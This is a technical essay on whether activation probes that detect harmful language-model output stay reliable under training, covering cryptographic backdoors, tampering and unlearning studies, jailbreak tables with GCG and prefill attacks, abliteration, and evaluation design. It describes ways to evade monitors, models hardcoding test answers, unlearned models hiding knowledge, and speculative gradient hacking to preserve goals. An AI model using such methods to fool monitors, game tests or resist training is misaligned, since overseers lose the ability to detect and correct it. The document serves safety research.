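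Suppose the honest version of the training algorithm always produced a perfectly robust classifier, with no adversarial examples (slightly altered inputs that change the decision). The dishonest version's classifier would look the same, yet every input would have an adversarial example. An attack program that could find one efficiently would tell the two classifiers apart, which the theorem rules out. So every efficient attack must fail on the dishonest classifier, apart from a negligible chance of success. If a client bought the classifier from a supplier to use as a detector, the client's testers would get the same clean result whether no input had an adversarial example or every input did.

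The perfectly robust honest classifier is an important idealisation. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, people without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides. The honest network must then be about as easy to attack, because otherwise the difference would reveal the backdoor. In that case the backdoor is undetectable, but its key adds little to what any attacker could do.

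Their own result avoids this weakness for a class of deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random compression of the input. Even an observer with unlimited computing power could barely tell the honest and backdoored networks apart. Someone with the key can find, for every input, a distant input that produces almost the same output, but no efficient program can find any such pair without the key. Because the two kinds of network are nearly indistinguishable, honest networks of this class also contain such pairs, which are vulnerabilities that nobody planted and no efficient program can find.

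That is the reverse of the usual adversarial example, and it isn't obfuscation of a language model. If a harmful text produces nearly the same output as a harmless one, it has lost its harmful effect as well as its trace. Language models also don't have the fixed random first layer that the theorem requires. But the theorem does show, under the usual cryptographic assumptions, that a search can fail even when there is something to find.

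Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that for any neural network, there is a second one, of similar size and one layer deeper, that gives the same output on every input but that gradient descent cannot change. The gradient of any loss is zero at its weights. They meant this as a warning to clients who hope to remove a backdoor with a little extra training. It also means that two networks can agree on every input and respond completely differently to training, so no test of inputs and outputs alone can predict what training will do.

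Such a network has to be built deliberately, and a test that also reads activations might distinguish the two. But a developer who wants to predict the effect of training from attack results needs a further assumption about how the network works internally.

### Spotting a trigger at run time

A probe doesn't have to say whether a model contains a backdoor. It has to judge one input at a time, which may be easier. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned this task into a game between an attacker and a defender:

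1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f, which answers 0 or 1 to each input.
2. Chance picks one input from the distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that differs from f on the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives, with equal probability, either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must say which.

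The defender sees the full description of whichever function it receives. Without the random draw in the second step, the attacker could choose two functions that agree almost everywhere and use an input on which they differ as the trigger. The defender would then have no way to tell which function was the original and which was the altered copy.

If computing time is unlimited, the outcome depends on the VC dimension d of the class of functions that the attacker may use. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination, and it measures how flexible the class is. The best defender wins with probability

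max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(dε) )

where Θ(dε) means a quantity proportional to dε, up to constant factors. The defender therefore wins almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender can win by training several new functions, each on a small sample of the suspect function's own answers, and having them vote on the input in question. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function, the defender flags the input. Each sample contains about 1/(5ε) answers, so it has at most a one-in-five chance of including an input whose answer the attacker changed. With d = 100 and ε equal to one in a million, each sample contains 200,000 answers, and the proof puts the defender's total chance of error at about 0.15% with enough votes. With ε equal to one in a thousand, each sample contains only 200 answers, and the proof gives no useful guarantee.

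When computing time is limited, an efficient defence exists if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class. But for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, Christiano and colleagues proved under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient defender does noticeably better than chance. The two circuits in the proof differ on a single input, and the defender is given both the circuit and that input.

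Small logic circuits are roughly as expressive as neural networks, so whichever efficient detector the developer chooses, a training claim will be false for some of the weights a network could have. If the claim is true of the networks that training produces, something about the training process must keep the model away from those weights.

The study also includes an encouraging case, a defence for decision trees that resembles a probe. A decision tree sorts an input by applying a series of tests, and in a tree of moderate size a random input rarely goes deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must sit at the end of a long path in either the original tree or the altered one. The defender can therefore count the tests applied to the input, which takes no more time than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic when it examines how a function produced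 its output. The proof for decision trees requires all inputs to be equally likely.

The obvious extension to logic formulas fails, though. It would monitor each gate, the basic unit of a formula, and raise an alarm when the gate receives an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found two formulas that give the same answer on every input and contain the same backdoor. In one, the trigger causes an event inside the formula that almost never happens otherwise. In the other, no gate receives a combination rarer than one in eight. Monitoring single gates would therefore catch the trigger in the first formula but miss it in the second.

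### Training as the adversary

Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) became interested in backdoors because they worried that ordinary training might produce a model that behaves well whenever it sees signs of being in training and badly otherwise. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats the training process as the attacker. An unconstrained attacker always wins, so the theory has to impose some constraint, and any particular constraint may be unrealistic.

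Voting depends on the constraint that the trigger is random, because the small samples used to train the new functions will then probably not include it. In a model that learned to misbehave by itself, the trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning, and training new models might reproduce the problem the defender wanted to detect. ARC concedes that its best strategies seem to rely on this flaw in the analogy between inserted backdoors and learned misbehavior.

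The paper also considers it rather unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as the cryptographic circuits in its proof. A trained network could still be hard to read in a looser sense, as most networks already are. Unlike the defender in the game, the developer can watch the whole training process. In the circuit proof, the attacker uses a secret key, and a defender who had the key would easily recognise the trigger.

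A theorem from October 2026 supports the view that training cannot produce every kind of hidden backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who install a backdoor only by labelling training examples, some of which contain the trigger. If training succeeds, the model has learned from those labels to recognise the condition that sets off the backdoor, so an efficient training procedure that installs a condition is also an efficient algorithm for learning it. Attackers therefore cannot install by this method a condition that is too hard to learn. If a condition is learnable, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover it by rerunning the same procedure.

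Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using two backdoors of the same mathematical form. In one, the secret was a single position in the input, and the attacker's success rate at installing the backdoor rose together with the defender's success rate at recovering it. In the other, a random key made recovery as hard as a standard cryptographic problem, and both success rates stayed at chance.

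Kaneko's theorem covers information that reaches the model through labels. Goldwasser and colleagues' provider uses the random numbers instead, so the two results are compatible. The theorem only partly covers training against a probe, because gradients that pass through the probe carry much more information than labels do. An encoding can also be easy to learn and still defeat a particular detector. The earlier re-encoding as a product of two numbers, for example, defeats any linear probe. The theorem limits the most extreme kind of hiding, which a developer with a linear probe has the least reason to worry about.

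### Evidence from tampering with models

Under the theory, a model can have one kind of robustness without the other, but in real models the two might still occur together. If they usually did, a developer could estimate one from the other. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test, comparing attacks through inputs with attacks that alter a model's activations or weights.

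They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used eight methods to make it "unlearn" biology that could help someone build a weapon. They saved the model at several stages of this training, which gave them 65 versions. They then attacked each version with five attacks that changed only the input and six that tampered with the model. An attack succeeded if it made the model answer more questions correctly on WMDP-Bio, a four-option test of hazardous biology knowledge on which guessing scores 0.25. The table gives the accuracy of the original model and of the best version from each of four methods.

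| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Representation rerouting, the circuit-breaker technique, seemed to remove the knowledge almost completely when tested only with input attacks. Tampering attacks recovered nearly all of it. Fine-tuning was especially effective, though no fine-tuning attack took more than 16 steps or used more than 128 examples. That little data can hardly have taught the model the subject from scratch, so most of the knowledge must have remained in the weights.

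Input attacks gave nearly the same result for rerouting and TAR, but tampering raised rerouting's score by 0.40 and TAR's by 0.08. Rerouting also resisted input attacks better than RMU did, but it resisted tampering less well. TAR's resistance to tampering is less impressive than it looks, because its models struggled to write fluently, and a model that has lost much of its general ability is also harder to teach.

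However, Che and colleagues found that the success of different attacks was correlated across the 65 versions. Where editing activations, deleting some weights or fine-tuning on unrelated text recovered more knowledge, input attacks also tended to recover more. A principal component analysis, which summarizes many measurements with a few underlying patterns, found that three patterns explained 89% of the variation in success across the eleven attacks. The better of two attacks that fine-tuned the model on biology papers also did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 versions, and at least as well as private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of them.

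This is evidence that the weaknesses are related, and it makes fine-tuning a useful stress test. If a model's suppressed knowledge stays suppressed under fine-tuning, a prompt will probably not recover it either. But fine-tuning may still recover knowledge that prompts cannot, as rerouting shows.

It is easy to read too much into the 89%, however. If all attacks exploited the same weakness, one pattern would be enough to explain the variation. The leading pattern separated fine-tuning on biology from all the other attacks, which is close to the distinction in question. Che and colleagues also don't describe putting the attacks on a common scale before the analysis, so those with the largest gains probably account for much of the variation. All 65 versions came from one base model, and up to nine of them shared an unlearning method, so they are far from independent. When the researchers repeated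 the study on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, they found no clear evidence of a reliable correlation between tampering and input attacks, which they attributed to the small number of models.

A correlation between the two kinds of failure is compatible with the toy example. If b drops from 0 to −0.3 while c stays at 0.3, every ordinary harmful text still scores at least 0.64 and sets off the alarm. But an attacker who sets n = 1 now gets a score of 0.4 and evades the probe, which was impossible when b was 0. Both kinds of failure reduce the same margin between the scores and the threshold, so they would correlate across many models with different margins, even though neither claim implies the other for any single model.

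### Safeguards that fail in opposite ways

Every version in that study had learned the hazardous biology and then learned to suppress it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, compared circuit breakers with removing documents about hazardous biology from the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered data. Their stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents and did not visibly harm the models' other abilities.

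The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, far more than Che and colleagues had needed to undo the other methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid the circuit breakers. A company could undo circuit breakers this way by accident, since companies routinely fine-tune models on their own documents.

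The ranking reversed when the prompt contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models could then answer well, but models with circuit breakers could not. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model combined the strengths of both methods, though no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

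Filtering resisted training but failed on inputs, and the other safeguard did the opposite. The comparison is slightly unfair to filtering, because the prompt supplied the knowledge instead of extracting it from the model, and a person who already had the abstract might not need the model's help.

Both studies measured what a model could be made to answer. Neither tested a detector, so they don't directly show whether harmful content escapes one. A model could recover all its hazardous knowledge and still set off a probe whenever it used that knowledge. Tampering also differs from the kind of training that the training claim is about. An attacker who fine-tunes a model is looking for bad weights, whereas a developer wants to know which weights a particular run will reach. The studies support the separation between inputs and training by analogy, and how far that separation applies to activation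 detectors has yet to be measured.

### What an attack reveals about training

Suppose an attacker finds a prompt whose activations a monitor scores as harmless, even though the model's later layers turn them into harmful text. This shows that the model can already use an encoding that the monitor misses. Training could in principle teach the earlier layers to produce the same encoding for ordinary requests.

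A successful attack on a detector shows that it has blind spots, but training may not lead a model to exploit them, because training follows whatever lowers the loss most easily from where the model starts. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, GRPO policies learned to exploit the lie detector's blind spots, while DPO policies mostly did not. Attacking the detector beforehand would have revealed the blind spots but would not have settled the outcome of training.

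A failed attack is less informative, partly because the search may have missed something. More fundamentally, even a perfect search covers only the activations that some text can produce with the current weights. Training changes the weights and so makes other activations possible. Mishra and colleagues' theorem about steered activations gives an idea of how much of the activation space no prompt can reach. An attacker's failure does not rule out obfuscation there.

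Training does have to go further to defeat a probe with a wide margin. In the toy model with c = 0.8, an attacker can evade the probe, and b has to fall by 0.34 before the first ordinary harmful text escapes it. With c = 0.3, no attacker can evade the probe, and b has to fall by 0.44. Complete resistance to attack therefore adds 0.1 to the distance, and gradient descent will cover that if lower scores keep reducing the loss.

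## Cases that combine the two or fit neither

Some failures don't fit neatly into either category when classified by what changes, who searches for the change, when it happens and which later inputs it affects. For example, an attacker may change the model's weights, or ordinary training may break a probe that the training didn't use.

### When an outsider changes the weights

Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in August 2026. Anthropic's researchers weakened its refusals with "abliteration", which removes the direction in the activations that leads a model to refuse. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks.

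Here an attacker changes the model's weights, so even plainly worded requests can then get harmful answers. If the attacker does this by fine-tuning, they choose the goal and the data, and the training algorithm searches for the weights. Prompt attacks on the original model are therefore poor evidence about the altered one. Tampering experiments like those of Che and colleagues are more relevant.

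Removing a model's refusals isn't obfuscation in itself, because a probe for harmful content may still fire. An outsider who runs a private copy has little need for obfuscation, since they can leave the probe out. Fine-tuning by outsiders matters for detection mainly when the provider hosts the resulting model, as when a company lets customers fine-tune a model on their own documents. The provider can then refit the probe to each customer's version.

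A safeguard that withstands one change to a model's weights may fail under another. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, models trained against updated probes held up well against abliteration because their safety did not depend on refusing, but ordinary fine-tuning easily undid the same kind of training.

An outsider can also poison the training data by planting examples that the developer then trains on. A backdoor attack of this kind requires a change to the weights and, later, an input containing the trigger. Ordinary inputs are unaffected, so tests on ordinary traffic would not reveal the backdoor. Attackers can also target the detector. Anthropic has studied when a backdoor planted in a safety classifier's fine-tuning data would escape testers who see only inputs and outputs (*Alignment Science Blog*).

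### Drift when no detector was involved

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to answer medical questions and keeps using a probe trained before the fine-tuning. Training changes the model's weights, but it rewards better medical answers, not a lower probe score. The score could just as well rise and cause false alarms.

Such accidents may be mild. If training moves an activation of 4,096 numbers in a random direction, the part of that movement along the probe's direction w is typically about 1/64 of its length, since 64 is the square root of 4,096. A push of the same length straight along w would change the score about 64 times as much. But real drift isn't random, and training on anything related to harm could easily move the directions that represent it.

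The measurements are also mixed. Tsatsos's probes still worked on successors of the original models, whereas Dingeto's soon performed near chance. In Wehner and Fritz's single runs, older probes degraded less after fine-tuning on toxic comments than after DPO with a text classifier's labels.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) offers indirect evidence that some internal signals survive. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to give wrong advice on car maintenance. When they asked it for ways to make money quickly, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many directions called features, and found a "misaligned persona" feature that became more active in models with this sort of broad misbehaviour. Pushing the activations along that direction increased the misbehaviour, and pushing them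 the other way reduced it.

OpenAI sees this as a possible basis for an early warning system during training. But the researchers looked for features that had become more active in the misbehaving models, so they were bound to pick one that still worked. A developer, by contrast, has to choose a probe before knowing what the next round of training will do.

Fine-tuning also seems to reuse the functions that a model's neurons acquired in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found this by examining individual neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. A neuron is a unit inside a layer that adds a fixed list of numbers to the activation, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires.

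The researchers also tested whether neuron readings help an auditor. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the figures. Claude Opus 5.5 audited 58 fine-tuned models with hidden behaviours, three times each. It identified the behaviour in 40% of audits when it saw only the model's outputs, in 61% when it could also steer the model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and in 75% when it had the neuron readings as well.

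One of these models talked about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. No audit prompt mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. If neurons keep their functions through fine-tuning, many old probes should keep working too. But these models differed from their originals only by small LoRA adapters, and longer training could change much more.

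### Unlearning that hides answers from a test

Shone and Dunlap also examined 23 public models that had undergone unlearning to remove knowledge useful for cyberattacks. The usual test is WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Many of the models seemed to have lost this knowledge, and some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

That test asks the model to pick a letter from A to D. Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly. Infobae, a Spanish-language news site, points out that this comparison doesn't measure whether the models could help someone carry out an attack.

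The models' test scores fell for two different reasons. In the models that looked best on the standard test, certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text than before, but stayed quiet on other text. This extra activity disrupted the calculation of the answer. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, with the subject as the trigger. Other methods, including gradient ascent and TAR, produced models that seemed to compute the answer in their middle layers and then suppress it near the output. These methods also did more damage on unrelated text.

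According to 凤凰网, undoing the change to a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons in each model made some of the suppressed answers rank first again in several models. Resetting randomly chosen neurons did almost nothing. With two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, the correct answer ranked first on 32% to 47% of questions, and removing a single direction from the activations raised this to between 72% and 84%. Removing a direction can't teach a model cybersecurity, so the models must still have had the knowledge. Because their starting rates were below half, these models were presumably not among the 14, so that count probably understates how many models were hiding knowledge.

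Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) found that models which passed standard tests of forgetting looked different when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. *Erase or Hide?* reports that widely used unlearning methods create neurons that suppress the target knowledge without erasing it, and proposes a training penalty to prevent this.

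Unlearning is almost the reverse of training-induced obfuscation, because the harmful answers mostly disappear from the output while the knowledge remains inside the model. It hides that knowledge from tests of outputs rather than from detectors. A detector that reads the middle layers might well find an answer that the model suppresses in later layers, and neurons that fire 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text are practically a detector for that subject. A probe trained before unlearning might still misread the model, because such a large change in the activations could push its score either way.

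A developer could avoid the problem by keeping dangerous knowledge separate from the start. Anthropic, working with AE Studio, has tried adding groups of extra neurons to a model and updating only those groups when the model trains on material about a dangerous subject, so that the developer can remove them later. The results are preliminary, and Anthropic has not used the method in any production model.

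### Retraining on flagged conversations

A developer with a working detector has a ready supply of examples of what the model should stop doing. Using them creates a loop:

1. Users send requests, and the detector flags some of the conversations.
2. The developer collects the flagged answers, writes better ones and trains the model to prefer them.
3. The developer deploys the new model with the same detector.
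4. Users try again, some of them rewording requests that no longer work, and the detector flags a new batch.

The detector began as a defence against users, but in step 2 it also supplies training labels, much like Cundy and Gleave's lie detector. No gradient passes through it, and the developer may not think of this as training against a detector.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 harmful answers a month and the detector catches 900 of them. Each round of retraining eliminates 80% of the kinds of answer that the detector catches and has no effect on the rest.

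| | Harmful answers | Flagged | Missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| After one round | 280 | 180 | 100 | 64% |
| After two rounds | 136 | 36 | 100 | 26% |

In this example, retraining makes the model much safer by cutting harmful answers by 86%, but the developer sees only that flagged answers have fallen by 96%. The detector now misses about three quarters of the remaining harmful answers, even though no answer's score has changed, because retraining removed the answers it was good at catching. A falling detection rate therefore does not by itself show that the model's representations have moved. Running the same text through the old and new models, as Wong and colleagues did, would distinguish a change in representations from a change in the mix of answers.

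Later rounds could make matters worse. Cundy and Gleave's DPO policies mostly didn't learn to evade the detector, because they were trained on a fixed set of answers. In the loop, each batch comes from the latest model, and the next round of training uses the detector's scores for that batch. That restores some of the exploration that makes reinforcement learning risky, although the loop runs only a few rounds a year, far slower than reinforcement learning's thousands of training steps.

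Users also search for ways to get past the detector. Only their failed attempts end up in the training data, so the model learns to resist disguises that were already failing. If the developer treats unflagged conversations as good examples, training may even reinforce harmful answers that the detector missed.

Refitting the detector after each round corrects for drift, but only for the kinds of content in its labelled examples. If the old detector supplies the new labels, the new detector misses the same kinds of content. Someone has to find the 100 missed answers another way, such as by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations.

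### When the model itself moves its activations

A model might also change its own activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked models to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". They then measured how closely the activations on the sentence aligned with a direction representing the word. The alignment was weaker when models were told not to think about the word than when they were told to, but still stronger than with no instruction. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had similar effects to a direct instruction.

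In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) turned this into a benchmark and ran it on 25 open-weight models. To find the direction for "bread", they gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread", took the activation at the last token and subtracted the average activation for unrelated words. The model then copied out neutral sentences under various instructions, and the researchers measured how far its activations extended along that direction.

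Every model could raise a concept on request, and nearly all could adjust its strength on a scale from 1 to 4. Most could lower a concept to about its ordinary level, but seldom below it. None could confine the change to one layer. Overall scores ranged from 0.059 to 0.538, where 1 is perfect control.

Size and ability did not predict this score. Llama 3.1 8B, an old and fairly weak model, scored highest, and newer models in most families scored lower than older ones. Models can develop control without being taught it. In two Olmo models, the score rose from 0.09–0.23 early in pretraining to about 0.4 in the finished models.

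Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, gave a model a harder task without naming the concept. The model saw up to 256 sentences, each labelled 0 or 1 according to the model's own activations along some direction, and had to produce activations that matched one of the labels. It did best on a direction that separated moral from immoral behaviour and on directions along which activations vary a lot. Most other directions were much harder to control.

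When the model wrote its own sentence, it could succeed partly by choosing suitable words, since a sentence about a kind act produces the matching activations by itself. When the researchers supplied the sentence, a much smaller effect remained. Larger models generally had more control in this study, unlike in Kowalski and colleagues' benchmark. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, concludes that models' access to their internal states depends heavily on context, for reasons researchers don't yet fully understand.

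Ji-An and colleagues recommend that detectors read directions that models control poorly. That could be hard to do well, because activations tend to vary little along those directions, and Emneby and colleagues found that a probe can pick up low-variance directions that merely happen to correlate with its label.

In all these experiments, the researchers told the model what to do in the prompt. Judged by the four questions, these cases are closer to an attacker writing the input than to a model acting on its own, and a user could write the same instructions.

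Kowalski and colleagues found that instructed suppression could evade several kinds of activation monitor in simple tasks. But a model copying a sentence about a crowded bus doesn't need the concept of bread, so a monitor that finds no bread may be correct. Obfuscation would require the model to use the concept while hiding it from the monitor. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) gives a closer example, in which a model has to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives and must first represent knives to avoid them. A model carrying out a harmful request would need to represent the harmful content even more.

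The LessWrong post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* points to evidence in models' writing that they sometimes consider how their current behaviour will affect later versions, and in some cases describe those versions as their future selves. A model that reasoned this way could try to preserve bad goals as well as good ones.

A model's beliefs are hard to infer from its writing, though. After training for capability, some of OpenAI's models reasoned so elaborately about how they were being graded that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training. A model can also recognise a test but be wrong about which behaviour earns the reward.

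If a model combined this reasoning with control of its activations, it could in principle interfere with its own training. Kowalski and colleagues also raise this possibility, which is called gradient hacking. With the probe loss from earlier, max(0, 1 + z), a model that kept its score z below −1 while writing a harmful answer would make both the loss and its gradient zero, so the probe term would not change the behaviour.

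To do this deliberately, the model would have to know or guess what the probe measures, lower that score without being asked, and keep using the harmful content in some other form. The LessWrong post provides evidence about the effects of a model's behaviour, not of its activations. The control experiments showed that models can lower a concept's score on request, but only when they didn't need the concept for the task. Deliberate hiding is therefore inferred from two separate abilities, and neither line of research has demonstrated the hardest step, which is using the content while hiding it.

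## What an evaluation must test for each safety claim

A developer who relies on a detector needs separate experiments to test whether users can get past it and whether training has hidden anything from it.

### Testing whether users can evade the detector

To support the claim that users cannot evade a detector, testers have to attack it adaptively, using its scores or those of a close copy to choose their prompts. A judge also has to confirm that the resulting answers are harmful. An ordinary test set can't support this claim because attackers don't pick their prompts at random.

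The operator should choose the detector's threshold before the attacks begin, at a false positive rate that would be tolerable on real traffic. Otherwise the testers could lower the threshold until the detector caught every attack, along with a large share of harmless requests.

Each model update calls for a new round of attacks, because the update may have changed the activations that a probe reads. It helps to measure the catch rate at two thresholds, the existing one and one reset to give the original false positive rate. Suppose that before an update the detector flagged 1% of harmless requests and caught 90% of attacks, and that at the same threshold it now flags 0.1% and catches 50%. The operator is currently protected against only 50% of the attacks. If lowering the threshold until the detector flags 1% of harmless requests again brings the catch rate back to 90%, the operator only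 has to change the threshold. If the catch rate recovers only to 60%, the operator needs a new probe.

Replaying saved attacks against the new model takes little effort and is worth doing, but a low success rate may only mean that the prompts are outdated.

Even good adaptive testing can't rule out successful attacks. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate for attempts of that kind could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence, and the result sets no limit on the success rate of a new technique. Finding no successful attack therefore means little unless the testers also report how long they tried and what they knew about the detector.

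### Testing whether training hid the behaviour

To test the claim that training did not hide a behaviour, the evaluator must establish what the finished model does before checking whether any detector flags it. The judge of the model's behaviour must not have access to the detector's scores or be trained on its labels. Otherwise, the judge and the detector would tend to miss the same answers, and the evaluation would record an improvement that never happened.

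Judging harm from the text alone is difficult. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* first used simple rules to set aside gibberish, such as endless repetition. It then had a language model categorize the remaining answers, telling it to consider whether a malicious user would get anything useful out of them. Some answers began as if the model were complying, then called software functions that do not exist. A judge unfamiliar with the software, or one looking only for refusals, would count these answers as harmful.

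The evaluator then labels a new set of the finished model's answers and runs the original, held-out and refitted probes on the activations that the model computed while writing them. Activations from a frozen copy of the model are not an adequate substitute, and relying on them is the likely weakness of the ProFIL audit described earlier. If the judge still finds some harmful answers, comparing the probes' results helps explain what training did.

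| Original probe | Held-out probes | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Work | Works | Training did not hide the remaining harmful answers from these probes |
| Fails | Work | Works | Training got around this particular probe |
| Fails | Fail | Works | The representation moved, and probes fitted before training are out of date |
| Fails | Fail | Fails | The content is gone or in a form these probes can't read, or the labels are wrong |

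To count as working, a detector should catch most harmful answers at the agreed false positive rate; a high AUROC isn't enough. The evaluation should also report the result at the old threshold.

Held-out probes are a weaker check if they closely resemble the probe used in training. A second probe fitted to the same examples at the same layer is nearly a copy of the first, so whatever defeats one will probably defeat the other. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a July 2026 post by a researcher at the AI safety group Aether, recommends holding out probes fitted to different data and different layers.

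Successful training also leaves few harmful answers to test with. If one answer in a hundred is harmful, the evaluator has to collect and judge 10,000 answers to get 100 harmful ones. Jailbreaking the model or feeding it harmful text from elsewhere would be faster, but the activations in those cases may differ from the ones that accompany a harmful answer to an ordinary user, which is the case the claim is about.

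### When nobody can supply the labels

A refitted probe is trained from scratch on the finished model, which makes it seem the most reliable of the three. But it can learn only the distinction its labels mark, and wrong labels can make a bad probe look better than a good one.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are lies, and the labeller catches the 60 clumsy lies but marks the 40 subtle ones as honest. One probe gives all 100 lies the same high score and every honest answer the same low score. Its AUROC against the faulty labels is 0.98, because the 40 subtle lies count as false alarms. Another probe detects only the clumsy lies and gets a perfect 1.0. An evaluator who trusts these figures will deploy the probe that misses 40% of the lies.

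Random labelling mistakes do less damage than systematic ones, because a probe can't learn to reproduce them on new answers. The labeller's mistakes will be systematic whenever some kinds of misbehaviour leave no trace in the text. *Misalignment classifiers*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that deliberate misbehaviour isn't really a property of what a model wrote. One model may fail a test of dangerous abilities because it doesn't know the answers, while another gives the same wrong answers on purpose. A labeller who sees only the text can't label both cases correctly.

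This limit is a problem because these cases are where a developer most needs a detector that reads activations. If the lie were evident from the text, a classifier that reads text would often be enough.

This problem has partial workarounds. The MASK benchmark compares a model's answers under pressure with its stated beliefs, but this fails if the model also lies about its beliefs. Researchers can also instruct a model to lie, although Kumar found that many of the "lies" were correct answers. Researchers can check for some misbehaviour mechanically. *Misalignment classifiers* gives the example of AI agents that tampered with the program scoring their work and could say afterwards that this was against the rules.

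An experiment from *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), described in *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, shows how much depends on having labels of this last sort. Taufeeque and colleagues trained models to write short Python functions and let them see the test that would score each one. A length penalty favoured hardcoding the expected answer over solving the problem, and the models learned to hardcode. Before this training, general deception probes fitted to other kinds of text separated hardcoded from honest solutions with an AUROC of about 0.99. Afterwards, this fell to between 0.38 and 0.66. At the lower end, the probes tended to score hardcoded solutions as more honest than real ones. A new probe fitted to labelled examples of hardcoding had an AUROC of 1.00.

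Refitting worked because anyone can check whether a function simply returns the expected answer. If the model had lied about its intentions instead, an evaluator would have seen the old probes fail but would have had no labels to fit a new one.

The old probes may still have been right about deception. The share of the models' responses that endorsed hardcoding as acceptable rose from 10–40% to 45–65%. If a model has come to treat hardcoding as legitimate, a deception probe has less to detect, even though the developer still doesn't want the behaviour. An evaluator testing for hardcoding should therefore label responses for hardcoding rather than for deception.

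### A jailbreak table, read for both claims

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* includes both probe measurements and jailbreak tests, which makes it a good case for practice. The experimenters gave each finished model 40 harmful requests in three ways. The first was to ask plainly. The second was to add a string of 30 tokens found by GCG, a program that searches for a string that makes the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide:". The third was a prefill attack, which writes those opening words into the model's answer and lets the model continue. The table gives the average harmfulness of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

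| Model | Plain request | GCG | Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Mistral, DPO on 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Mistral, one linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Mistral, one linear probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Mistral, 16 non-linear probes, updated | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Llama, refusals removed | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Llama, refusals intact | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
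| Llama, DPO on 750 pairs | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Llama, one linear probe, frozen | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Llama, one linear probe, updated | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Llama, 16 non-linear probes, updated | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The GCG column is nearly useless as evidence of safety. On both original models, GCG produced *less* harmful answers than plain requests did, perhaps because the extra tokens confuse models that would have helped anyway. The Llama model with the lowest GCG score is the one trained with DPO, but it gives quite harmful answers to plain requests, so an attacker wouldn't need GCG.

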